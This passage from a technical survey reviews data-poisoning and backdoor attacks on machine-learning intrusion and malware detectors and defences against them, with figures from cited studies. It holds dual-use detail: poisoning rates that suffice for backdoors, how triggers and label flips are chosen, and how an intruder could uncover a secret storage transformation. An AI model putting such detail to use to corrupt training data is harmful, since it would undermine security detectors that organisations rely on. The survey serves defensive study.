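Looking for poisoned rows along the direction of greatest variance works if the poison causes that variance. When a share ε of the rows lies a distance *d* from the rest, it adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance in that direction. Suppose the variance along the trigger's direction would be 1 without the poison, and the variance in some unrelated direction is 2. With 1% poison, the trigger's direction becomes the most variable only if the poisoned rows lie more than ten standard deviations away. With 5% poison, 4.6 standard deviations are enough.

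Severi and colleagues tried the method on a neural network with their botnet backdoor, scoring each row using the network's internal representation of it. With 0.5% poison, the 1,000 highest-scoring rows included about 5 poisoned ones, and with 5% poison they included 54. Random selection would have found about 5 and 50. SPECTRE, a refinement that limits the poison's influence on the estimated averages and variances, did little better and often failed to finish.

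The method did no better on malware. In the study that introduced the 17-feature trigger, discarding the 15% of benign files with the highest scores removed 16% of the poisoned files when a trigger used rare values and 5% when it used co-occurring values.

#### Clusters

Clustering groups similar rows, which can expose poisoned rows that lie far from normal data. *Defending OC SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks* tests this on a detector that learns a boundary around a single class. Poisoning reduced the detector's accuracy to 50% in most settings. The researchers then cleaned the training data with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups rows with many close neighbours and treats isolated rows as noise. Accuracy returned to about its original level, and sometimes exceeded it.

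A backdoor can instead produce a dense group of poisoned rows, because many of them share the same trigger. But ordinary benign software also forms dense groups. In the study that introduced the malware trigger, a related algorithm used against co-occurring values removed 27% of the poison and 38% of all the files labelled benign, so discarding the same share of those files at random would have removed more of the poison.

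Severi and colleagues designed a defence that decides which groups to trust:

1. Train a decision tree and keep only the features it relies on most. For the botnet data, the researchers kept 4 of about 1,100.
2. Cluster the rows labelled benign by these features. A clean-label attacker who wants malware to pass can only have poisoned this class.
3. Assume that the largest cluster is clean, and train a model on it together with all the malicious rows.
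4. Measure how badly this model misclassifies each remaining cluster. Add the clusters with the smallest errors to the training data, retrain, and repeat until 80% of the clusters are in.
5. Discard the remaining clusters, or "patch" them by overwriting their most important features with values from the accepted rows.

The method relies on the early models being trained on data without the trigger. These models haven't learned to associate the trigger with benign traffic, so they tend to make large errors on the poisoned clusters, which keeps those clusters near the end of the queue.

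For a gradient boosting model, discarding the last clusters reduced the attack's success rate from 51–88% to at most 6.5%. The method worked less well against the traffic that Severi and colleagues generated to look natural. Between 31% and 65% of that poison was in the accepted clusters, although they argue that this trigger is also less effective. An attacker who knows about the defence could build a trigger from less important features, but this would probably weaken the backdoor.

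#### The cost of discarding good rows

Filters also remove clean data. Suppose a filter catches all 714 poisoned rows in the botnet data at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, but also flags 5% of the roughly 142,000 clean rows. It then discards about 7,100 clean rows, or ten for every poisoned one. These are the unusual rows, such as traffic from a rarely used service, and a detector trained without them may later raise false alarms about that service.

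Severi and colleagues measured this loss in performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of attacks detected. After they discarded the suspicious clusters, the gradient boosting model scored 86% to 97%, depending on the poisoning rate. Patching narrowed the range to 91% to 95%, but the attack then succeeded up to 11% of the time. A neural network trained on the filtered data scored only 46% to 65%. It raised false alarms on 0.8% to 1.6% of benign rows, compared with at most 0.2% for gradient boosting.

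*Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems* (2022) uses Nested Training, which adds noise to files' features and uses a group of models to identify the poisoned files. Noise affects poisoned files much more than clean ones, probably because their classification depends on a few exact trigger values. On the EMBER malware data, the method raised the detection rate for malware with the trigger from 3.4% to 93.2%.

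Removing poison may not explain all of that improvement. The trigger often hid malware even from models trained without any poison, and in that case Nested Training still raised detection from 3.6% to 93.2%. That gain must have come from something else, perhaps the use of several models. Severi and colleagues point out that training a group of models takes a lot of computation.

### Wrong labels

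Searching for label flips is simpler in principle, because a flipped label should not fit the example's features. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, in *Label sanitization against label flipping poisoning attacks*, proposed a way to correct such labels. As an online textbook from eCampusOntario explains it, the defender finds the *k* most similar examples to each training example and counts their labels. If the share with the most common label exceeds a threshold, the defender gives the example that label.

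Relabelling flows to match their nearest neighbours works well against scattered flips. Suppose an attacker flips 10% of the labels in a group of similar malicious flows, and the defender relabels a flow when more than 60% of its ten nearest neighbours share a different label. At least seven of the ten neighbours still have the correct label 99% of the time, so the defender restores nearly every flipped label. But if the attacker flips 70% of the labels in that group, about 65% of the flows have at least seven neighbours labelled "benign". The defender then changes any correct labels among those flows to "benign", which helps the attacker.

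Another approach compares each label with the predictions of models that did not train on that example. The defender divides the data into parts, trains a model on all but one, uses it to predict the labels of the part left out, and repeats this for every part. Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, uses these predictions. This approach has the same weakness against concentrated label flips, because every model learns from the same false majority.

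#### Where to look for the neighbours

Whether two examples count as similar depends on how the defender represents them. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They used no security data, so their results do not show how well label audits work on network traffic or malware.

FLIP is an attack that plants a backdoor by changing only labels, without adding a trigger to the victim's training images. The attacker first trains models on images that contain the trigger and records how the models change during training. The attacker then searches for labels that would make a model change in the same way when it trains on unaltered images. After FLIP changed 3% of the labels, a model classified 99.7% of trucks with the trigger, a faint wave pattern, as deer.

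Dey and Islam searched for the flipped labels by counting how many of an image's neighbours had a different label. For an attack that made dogs pass as cats, the AUC was only 0.546, barely better than guessing, when they measured similarity using the poisoned model's representations of the images. It rose to 0.967 with a public image model that had not been trained on the labels, and to 0.995 with a model trained on correct labels. A model trained on a false label learns to represent the image like others with that label, so fewer of the image's neighbours have a different label.

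They then retrained the model without the suspicious images. The table compares SPECTRE, applied inside the poisoned model, with an audit that uses the public model to compare each image with the average of every class.

| Attack | Defence | Images removed, of 50,000 | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck as deer | None | 0 | 99.7% |
| Truck as deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| Truck as deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 0.2% |
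| Dog as cat | None | 0 | 94.7% |
| Dog as cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 51.3% |
| Dog as cat | Class averages | 2,728 | 24.3% |

A better detection score did not always mean a safer model. In the dog attack, Confident Learning had a slightly higher AUC than the class-average audit, 0.959 against 0.951. But when both methods removed the same number of images, the attack still succeeded 67% of the time after Confident Learning and 26% after the class-average audit. This can happen because AUC measures the whole ranking, while the defender removes only the images at the top. The class-average audit was also easy to evade. When the attacker chose label flips to avoid it, the audit found 1.4% of them, while counting neighbours found 58.5%.

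Flow and malware features also come from programs that don't use the labels, so a defender could look for neighbours directly among the feature vectors. This would help only if similar vectors usually belong to the same class. That condition held unusually well for the public image model, where nearest neighbours alone could classify 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Dey and Islam caution that the audit may fail on unfamiliar kinds of data.

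Label audits cannot reliably find clean-label attacks, because the labels are correct. An audit might flag some poisoned files, since attackers get better results from benign files that resemble malware, but an analyst who checks such a file will confirm that it is harmless and keep it.

#### What a certificate guarantees

A defender can use a certificate instead of searching for flipped labels. The certificate proves that changing up to *m* training labels could not have altered the model's prediction for a particular input.

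One way to obtain such a guarantee is to divide the training data into parts by a rule that ignores the labels, train a separate model on each part, and let the models vote. A flipped label belongs to only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If *a* models vote for the winning class and *b* for the other, the number of flips that the verdict is certain to withstand is:

m = ⌈(a − b)/2⌉ − 1

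The brackets mean rounding up. If 80 models classify a flow as malicious and 20 as benign, the attacker needs at least 30 flips to produce a tie, so the verdict withstands any 29.

This figure is conservative, because a single flip often does not change a model's vote. Dey and Islam mention recent work that provides exact certificates for some types of model. An exact certificate fails only when a successful attack within the limit exists.

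A certificate covers one input at a time. It does not show that the verdict is correct or that the training data is clean, and a certificate for label changes does not cover altered features or added rows.

Guaranteeing protection against many flipped labels also requires many models. Hiding the SSH attack in CIC-IDS2017 takes about 2,950 flips, and a defender who relies on voting would need more than 5,900 models in complete agreement to withstand them. Each model would train on fewer than 500 of the 2.8 million flows, including one SSH attack flow on average, and so would learn very little about that attack. Severi and colleagues similarly note that certified defences often need impractically large groups of models, and they consider the loss of accuracy too great for security detectors.

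### Odd behaviour in the trained model

Activation clustering looks for poisoned examples using the activations of a neural network's last hidden layer, which the network uses to compute its final answer. The defender collects these activations for every example in a class and divides them into two clusters. In the benign class, clean flows should have the ordinary signs of benign traffic, while the model classifies poisoned flows as benign because of the trigger. If the two groups activate different neurons, the poisoned flows should form their own cluster.

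Chathoth and Lee tested this on PCAP-Backdoor, using benign traffic and malicious traffic that the trigger had made the model accept as benign. The malicious traffic was spread across both clusters. They also calculated silhouette scores, which approach 1 when examples are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. The score was 0.62 for two clusters, 0.73 for three and 0.72 for four, so two clusters did not describe the data well.

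This shows that the standard two-cluster test failed, but the activations may still contain signs of the trigger. Traffic from several devices may form several natural clusters, and Chathoth and Lee do not report how the malicious traffic was distributed when they used three or four clusters. They also clustered malicious traffic that carried the trigger, which a defender would not have before an attacker used the backdoor. A defender checking the training data would have to find the poisoned benign traffic instead.

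Severi and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the method fails. They applied it to the training data for their botnet backdoor at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, and it never identified the poisoned rows. The suspicious clusters contained 20 to 100 rows, far fewer than the attack had added. Severi and colleagues suggest that small networks for security data do not separate examples as clearly as the image networks the method was designed for.

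#### Searching for the trigger

Spelter and colleagues search for the feature that activates the backdoor instead of the poisoned rows. Their method has four steps:

1. Take flows that the model does not classify as benign and change one feature at a time. The defender tries adding the same amount to every flow, setting every flow to the same value, and substituting values from real benign flows. For each feature, the defender records the smallest change that makes a chosen share of the flows, such as 80%, pass as benign, and the highest share that passes.
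2. Train a reference model with the same design on a small set of trusted data. This uses distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one. The trusted data should contain no trigger, so the reference model should not learn the backdoor.
3. Repeat the search on the reference model and compare the results for each feature.
4. Rank the features by how much the two models differ, then repair the model.

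Comparing the poisoned model with a reference model is necessary because clean models are also sensitive to some features. When the trigger was the rate of packets sent back by the receiving machine, the search ranked that feature 21st using the poisoned model alone and first after the comparison.

To calculate the ranking, let *D* be the difference between the two models in the smallest change needed, divided by the largest such difference for any feature. Let *A* be the difference in the share of flows that pass, divided by its largest value in the same way. The score is:

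score = (D + A + √(D² + A²)) ÷ 3

When flow duration was the trigger, it had the largest *D*, which is 1 by definition, and an *A* of 0.88. This gave it a score of 1.07, while the next-highest feature scored 0.67.

In the third published case, the true trigger was the total time between packets sent back by the receiving machine, which ranked second with a score of 0.889. The rate of those packets ranked first with 0.914, although the attacker had not changed it. The two features are related in real traffic, which may be why poisoning one affected the model's response to the other. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) found something similar in image models in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*. Without knowing the attacker's trigger, they could construct new ones that worked as well or better. A defender should therefore examine several of the highest-ranked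 features.

A high score does not prove that a model is poisoned. The formula divides by the largest difference, so the feature with that difference scores at least 0.67, even if both models are clean and differ only slightly. The published rankings are all for poisoned models. Running the method on clean models would show how high a score must be to count as good evidence of a backdoor.

#### Removing the backdoor

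Once the defender has identified the likely trigger, they can delete or correct the training rows that contain it and train a new model. This removes the cause, but the defender needs the original data and has to look at the right feature. In the third case, a defender who searched only for unusual packet rates could have left the poison in place.

The other option is to prune the existing network. The defender compares how each neuron responds with and without the trigger, then switches off the neurons most responsible for the backdoor until the attack's success rate falls below a chosen level. Finally, the defender trains the network a little further on clean data it has not seen before, a step called fine-tuning. Spelter and colleagues report results for this option only, using the brute-force attack:

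| Share of training rows poisoned | ASR before repair | ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 100% | 1% |

Pruning nearly eliminated the backdoor in four of the five cases and preserved the model's normal performance. In the remaining case, a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. Spelter and colleagues note that this was the lowest poisoning rate at which the original attack always worked, but they do not explain why that would make the backdoor harder to remove. With only one result per rate, the difference could also be chance.

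#### How much the method depends on trusted data

The search needs trusted data for the reference model, and pruning needs clean data for fine-tuning. Spelter and colleagues did not vary the size of the trusted set or test the effect of poison in it.

A random sample of the training data would not be safe for training the reference model. At 50 poisoned rows per million, enough for a reliable brute-force backdoor, a sample of 10,000 rows has a 39% chance of including at least one. A sample of 100,000 would include five on average and almost certainly at least one. Correct labels might not help, because a distilled model is trained on the existing model's outputs, which are wrong for inputs with the trigger. If the reference model learned the backdoor too, the difference between the models would shrink and the trigger could rank lower.

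If the trusted set is very small, the reference model may differ from the original simply because it was trained on too few examples, which would raise the scores of harmless features.

Selective Amnesia is another repair method whose results can depend heavily on the amount of clean data. It trains a network on random wrong labels until the network forgets both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with clean data. Severi and colleagues found that a clean set of 1% did not stop their botnet backdoor. With 5%, the attack's success rate fell from 65% to 30%, and even 10% did not remove the backdoor completely.

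*PBP* presents a method for repairing malware detectors with only a small part of the training data. Many neural networks use stored averages and variances to rescale the values passing between layers, and a backdoor distorts the distribution of these values. The method adjusts the stored statistics so the model behaves more like a clean one. It also worked against Jigsaw Puzzle, the selective backdoor that earlier detection methods missed.

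### Protecting the stored data

The defences so far try to find or remove poison after it enters the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues propose a way to spoil rows that an intruder writes directly into the database. The organisation chooses a secret, reversible transformation T and stores T(x) in place of each row *x*. Before retraining, it applies the inverse to every stored row:

T⁻¹(T(x)) = x

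In their example, the transformation T doubles a flow's duration and divides its size by ten. A genuine flow that lasts 2 seconds and carries 240 bytes is stored in the database as 4 seconds and 24 bytes, and the inverse of T restores the original values before training. An intruder who does not know about T might insert a malicious flow of 2 seconds and 240 bytes labelled "benign". The inverse turns it into 1 second and 2,400 bytes, so the detector learns from a flow that does not resemble the intruder's malware. In their experiments, a transformation of this kind significantly reduced the effect of the poisoning.

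The defence depends on the intruder not knowing about the transformation. Apruzzese and colleagues assume that the intruder does not look for signs of it in the stored data, but an intruder who can read the database could easily discover it. The intruder could send one flow of known size and duration through the monitored network, find its stored row, and calculate both factors by division. The intruder could also copy existing malicious rows, which are already transformed, and label the copies benign.

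The transformation also does not stop attacks through real traffic or files, because the organisation transforms the resulting rows itself and later restores them exactly, including the poison. Flipped labels also survive, because the transformation changes only the features.

A keyed checksum would protect the database even if an intruder knew how the system worked. The organisation would compute a code from each row, its label and a secret key, and check the code before training. An intruder without the key could not produce valid codes for new or altered rows. The organisation would have to keep the key away from the database, and the codes would not reveal poison that was already there when the organisation created them.

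#### Recording and limiting sources

A provenance record lists where each row came from, when it arrived, which program computed its features and who assigned or changed its label. The record does not by itself show which rows are poisoned, but if the organisation later learns that a supplier or device was compromised, it can use the record to remove everything from that source and retrain.

The organisation can also limit how much of the training data any one source provides. If no source may supply more than 0.1% of the rows, an attacker who needs to poison 0.5% of them, as in the botnet backdoor, has to control at least five sources. This limit would not stop the brute-force backdoor of Spelter and colleagues, which needed at most 0.005%.

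A limit on each source's share of the whole dataset is also too loose for rare types of attack. SSH attack flows make up only 0.2% of CIC-IDS2017, so a source could supply about half of them under a 0.1% limit. Separate limits for each class would prevent this, but they would also exclude useful data when only one honest organisation has seen a new threat.

Such limits work only if the organisation can tell sources apart. The people who sent crafted files to Microsoft used Tor to hide their identity, and an attacker who can open many anonymous accounts can split the poison among them. The organisation could apply a single limit to all anonymous submissions combined.

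## How the three kinds of attack compare

Researchers usually test one kind of poisoning at a time, using their own data, model and measure of success. A few have tested two or more kinds on the same data.

### Flipped labels and packet triggers

Chathoth and Lee used label flipping as the baseline for PCAP-Backdoor, their attack that inserts bursts of packets into benign traffic. For each type of attack, they relabelled malicious training examples as benign until the detector missed all malicious traffic of that type. They had to flip 15% of the labels for fuzzing, 35% for wiretapping, 60% for Modbus flooding and 80% for the Mirai botnet. The packet trigger succeeded 39% to 98% of the time with 2% of the data poisoned, so it seems to need between 7 and 40 times less poison.

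The gap is partly due to the different success levels. Both the 80% and the 39% are for Mirai traffic, and hiding only 39% of it might take far fewer flips. Chathoth and Lee report no results in between. The model trained on flipped labels misses all traffic of the attacked type, whoever sends it, while the backdoored model misses only traffic that contains the bursts.

The label percentages are also ambiguous. The paper describes them as shares of all labels in the training set, but the attacker flips only malicious ones, so a figure of 80% requires a training set that is at least 80% malicious. If they are instead shares of the malicious labels, the median of the 12 published figures, 50%, equals the flipping threshold for clear-cut traffic. Under either reading, the attacker has to flip many labels because the false ones must outnumber the correct ones for a whole type of traffic. This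 requirement doesn't apply to a trigger that appears in no clean example, since there are no correct labels to outnumber.

An attacker who can change labels could use the same advantage by flipping the labels of only those examples that share an unusual pattern. In Dey and Islam's image experiments, changing 3% of the labels was enough to plant a backdoor. The comparison with the baseline in PCAP-Backdoor therefore reflects the difference between hiding all attack traffic and hiding only marked traffic as much as the difference between changing labels and changing packets.

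### The same access, used for different goals

*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* tests two attacks in which the attacker has the same access and can rewrite the stored flows that a detector replays at each update. Flipping every stored label cut accuracy to 0.5%. For the backdoor, the attacker wrote a timing pattern into some stored flows and labelled them benign. Accuracy then stayed at 99.9% with the smallest store and 97.8% with the largest, but in six of nine tests the detector classified 95% to 100% of the flows with the pattern as benign.

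The other three tests gave impossible success rates of 150% to 220%. The researchers had subtracted the clean model's errors from the poisoned model's and divided by the number of newly triggered flows, which was only 20 in one test, instead of counting the triggered flows that passed. They also left triggered flows from earlier rounds in the test set. These leftover flows probably also explain the drop in accuracy to 97.8%. If the researchers added the trigger to 10% of the targeted classes' test flows, about 4,900 flows carried it, and missing all of them would lower accuracy by the reported 2.2 percentage points. The backdoor may therefore have done almost no harm to accuracy on clean traffic.

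Nassiri and colleagues found a similar contrast in their two pretrained models. At a flip rate of 20%, one model lost less than one percentage point of accuracy and the other lost 12 to 13. Their backdoor, however, needed only ten poisoned rows out of 2,000.

### A federated comparison with weak evidence

Nowroozi and colleagues compared label flipping with feature poisoning in federated learning. Ten participants trained a neural network to separate benign from malicious traffic, and one of them poisoned 1% to 25% of its own data by either flipping labels or altering the most influential feature, which the researchers identified with a random forest. They used one dataset from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity (CIC) and one from the University of New South Wales (UNSW).

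They concluded that the server would easily notice label flipping but not feature poisoning, because only label flipping made accuracy collapse. On the CIC data, a clean model was 96.8% accurate. Flipping 1% of one participant's labels reduced accuracy to 4.3%, while altering the feature at the same rate left it at 96.4%. On the UNSW data, the clean model was 80.3% accurate. At a 2% rate, accuracy was 9.5% with label flipping and 85.3% with feature poisoning.

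The full results make this conclusion doubtful. The table shows label flipping on the CIC data. Loss is the error that training tries to reduce, and the table gives its average over the ten participants.

| Labels flipped by one participant | Accuracy of the shared model | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 0.642 |
| 1% | 4.3% | 0.736 |
| 3% | 96.8% | 0.678 |
| 5% | 77.4% | 0.680 |
| 10% | 3.2% | 0.750 |
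| 25% | 92.0% | 0.671 |

Flipping more labels did not consistently do more damage. A model that gives both classes a probability of one half has a loss of 0.693 (ln 2). Even the clean model did only slightly better than that. In all 33 runs of the two attacks, accuracy was above 50% when the loss was below 0.693 and below 50% when the loss was above it. The networks had apparently learned very little, and small differences decided which class they favoured. The accuracies of 96.8% and 3.2% add up to 100%, as they would if one model put every flow in the larger class and the other put every flow in the smaller one.

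The researchers also measured success differently for each attack. For label flipping, they measured accuracy against test labels that had all been reversed, so the success rate was roughly 100% minus the ordinary accuracy. By that measure, label flipping could succeed only by lowering the ordinary accuracy, which would be noticed. For feature poisoning, the success rate was almost the same as the ordinary accuracy (for example, 96.3% and 96.4%), which could simply mean that altering the feature made no difference to the model.

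### Why trees resist random flips but learn triggers

Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, compared four types of model on three datasets of traffic from connected devices: CICIoT2023, Edge-IIoTset and N-BaIoT. They flipped labels, inserted extreme values, added artificial outliers and altered malicious rows to look benign. Label flipping did the most damage, lowering accuracy by up to 40%. Logistic regression and a neural network were affected most, while a random forest and gradient boosting, both built from decision trees, were less affected. Altering malicious rows to look benign did serious damage to logistic regression and the neural network on CICIoT2023, but had little effect on the other two datasets.

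The paper does not give the poisoning rates, so label flipping may have done more damage only because the researchers corrupted more rows that way. None of the four attacks planted a backdoor, and a detector that resists random errors may still be vulnerable to a trigger.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested label flipping and triggers on small images of digits and clothing. With 20% of the labels flipped, logistic regression lost 7 percentage points of accuracy on the digits, and a random forest lost less than 1. Yet the trigger attack on the forest succeeded at least 99% of the time. The images had ten classes, which also makes random flips less harmful.

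The same happens with network traffic. The trigger in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bachl, Hartl and colleagues, 2019) was a slight variation in a packet-header value that normally stays constant within a flow. A random forest and a neural network both learned the trigger almost perfectly on two datasets and remained about 99% accurate or better on ordinary traffic.

To choose its questions, a decision tree can use Gini impurity instead of entropy. This is 2p(1 − p), where *p* is the share of malicious examples, and a question's gain is the amount by which it reduces the impurity. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016), in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise*, proved that if every label has the same chance *r* of being flipped, then with unlimited data:

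gain after flipping = (1 − 2r)² × gain before flipping

Flipping 20% of the labels reduces every gain to 36% of its earlier value, so the best question remains the best. The majority label at the end of each branch also stays the same if *r*, the fraction of labels flipped, is below one half. The proof requires many examples in every branch and does not cover one-sided flipping.

Suppose a branch contains 1,000 malicious rows and 20 rows labelled benign. If the 20 are random flips, a question that isolates one of them removes only about a twentieth of the impurity. The tree may still use that question, but few new flows will reach the small branch it creates. The trees in a forest train on different random samples, so they tend to make different mistakes, which the other trees outvote. If the 20 rows instead share a trigger, one question separates them all and removes the entire impurity.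 Many trees will use that question, so their votes will agree.

Bachl and colleagues found evidence for this explanation when they removed the branches that clean traffic rarely reached. On one dataset, the backdoor's success fell almost to zero. On the other, about 30% remained, probably because some clean flows also had the unusual variation.

Even random label flips can damage a random forest when there are enough of them. In *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022) trained a forest to recognise Android malware from the system calls that apps make. Its accuracy started at 98.8% and fell by 2.3 percentage points with 10% of the labels flipped, 6.6 with 20% and 22.6 with 35%. Randomly altering feature values hardly affected accuracy. Feature poisoning was the weaker attack here, although a few altered rows can plant a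 reliable backdoor when they share a pattern.

### What 1% means

Published poisoning rates are also percentages of different things. CIC-IDS2017, as prepared for the replay experiments, has 683,167 training flows, of which 159,904 are malicious. If each flow had 20 packets, there would be about 13.7 million packets. The table shows what an attacker can corrupt at a rate of 1%.

| What the 1% counts | Items corrupted | Share of flows affected |
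|---|---|---|
| Packets, one in each affected flow | 136,633 packets | 20% |
| Packets, all 20 in each affected flow | 136,633 packets | 1% |
| Flows | 6,832 flows | 1% |
| All labels | 6,832 labels | 1% |
| Malicious labels only | 1,599 labels | 0.23% |

The numbers of flows and labels are equal here only because each flow has one label. If the detector instead combined ten flows into each row, 1% of the labels would be 683, covering 6,832 flows. If it produced a row for every packet, as the detector in PCAP-Backdoor does, 1% of the labels would be 136,633.

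The 2% in PCAP-Backdoor covers the whole edited capture, not just the inserted packets. If that capture began with 1,000 packets and the attacker added three after each of 200 of them, the inserted packets would make up 600 of 1,600, or 37.5% of the capture and 0.75% of the whole training set. The share of affected rows is higher, because the inserted packets also change the running statistics computed for later packets.

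Removing duplicates changes the rate again. Nassiri and colleagues found that 41% of the rows in their copy of N-BaIoT were exact duplicates. If an attacker had poisoned 1% of the original rows, with no duplicates among the poisoned ones, removing the duplicates would have raised the poisoned share to 1.7%.

### The three kinds side by side

The table gives typical figures from the studies in this and earlier sections. The shares are in different units and the studies measure success differently, so the figures indicate scale only.

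| Attack | Access needed | Usual goal | Typical share of data | Effect on clean accuracy | What can reveal it | Shown on real traffic or files? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet-level, or its counterpart for files | Sending traffic, supplying captures or submitting files | Backdoor | 0.1–4% of rows or files | Usually small | Groups of similar rows that a model trained on trusted data misclassifies | Partly: researchers ran altered programs, but mostly edited traffic captures |
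| Feature-space | Writing to the stored data, or supplying rows | Backdoor, or moving the boundary | Backdoor: 0.002–0.5% of rows; moving the boundary: often 10% or more | Small for a backdoor, large for a moved boundary | Impossible combinations of values, or unusual sensitivity to one feature | Rarely for network traffic; industrial attacks used recorded and simulated sensor readings |
| Label flipping | The labelling process or its results | Lower accuracy, or hiding one type of attack | 10–50% of labels, or about half the labels of one type | Large if widespread, slight if limited to a rare type | Labels that do not fit the features, or low accuracy on one type of attack | Yes, with recorded traffic, since the features stay unchanged |

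### Should they be ranked?

Feature-space backdoors need the smallest share of poisoned data. Spelter and colleagues needed only a few thousandths of a percent of the rows. But that figure doesn't apply to an attacker who can only upload files, and who therefore has to build files that produce the poisoned feature values.

Some attackers can combine these kinds of attack. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* assumes an attacker who can both insert a trigger and flip the label. Its examples include uploading a poisoned dataset to a public hosting site such as Kaggle and bribing a company that labels data. Someone who publishes a whole dataset controls its traffic, features and labels. *RAMP* (2026), which studies clean-label attacks on malware detectors, notes that backdoors are usually easier to plant when the attacker can also flip labels, because the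 attacker can then force the link between the trigger and the chosen class.

As in the Microsoft case, an attacker can also cause false labels from outside. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026), the attacker alters programs so that antivirus products misjudge them, and a detector trains on the resulting labels. The researchers tested this on 30 malicious and 30 benign targets and eight detectors, first with labels from Microsoft Defender and then with the combined verdicts of 13 products. For the combined verdicts, they put the changes needed to mislead different products into the same file. The attack's success rate reached at least 90% against five of the detectors. The attack requires the same kind of access as file-level poisoning, but its effect resembles that of label flipping, so its place in any ranking would depend on whether the ranking measured access or effect.

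Who has access to the data and labels is a better basis for deciding what to protect first. A company that labels its own data but accepts files from strangers is more exposed to triggers in those files. A company that records its own traffic but pays another firm to label it is more exposed to flipped labels. If outsiders supply both the data and the labels, the company has to consider attacks that tamper with both.
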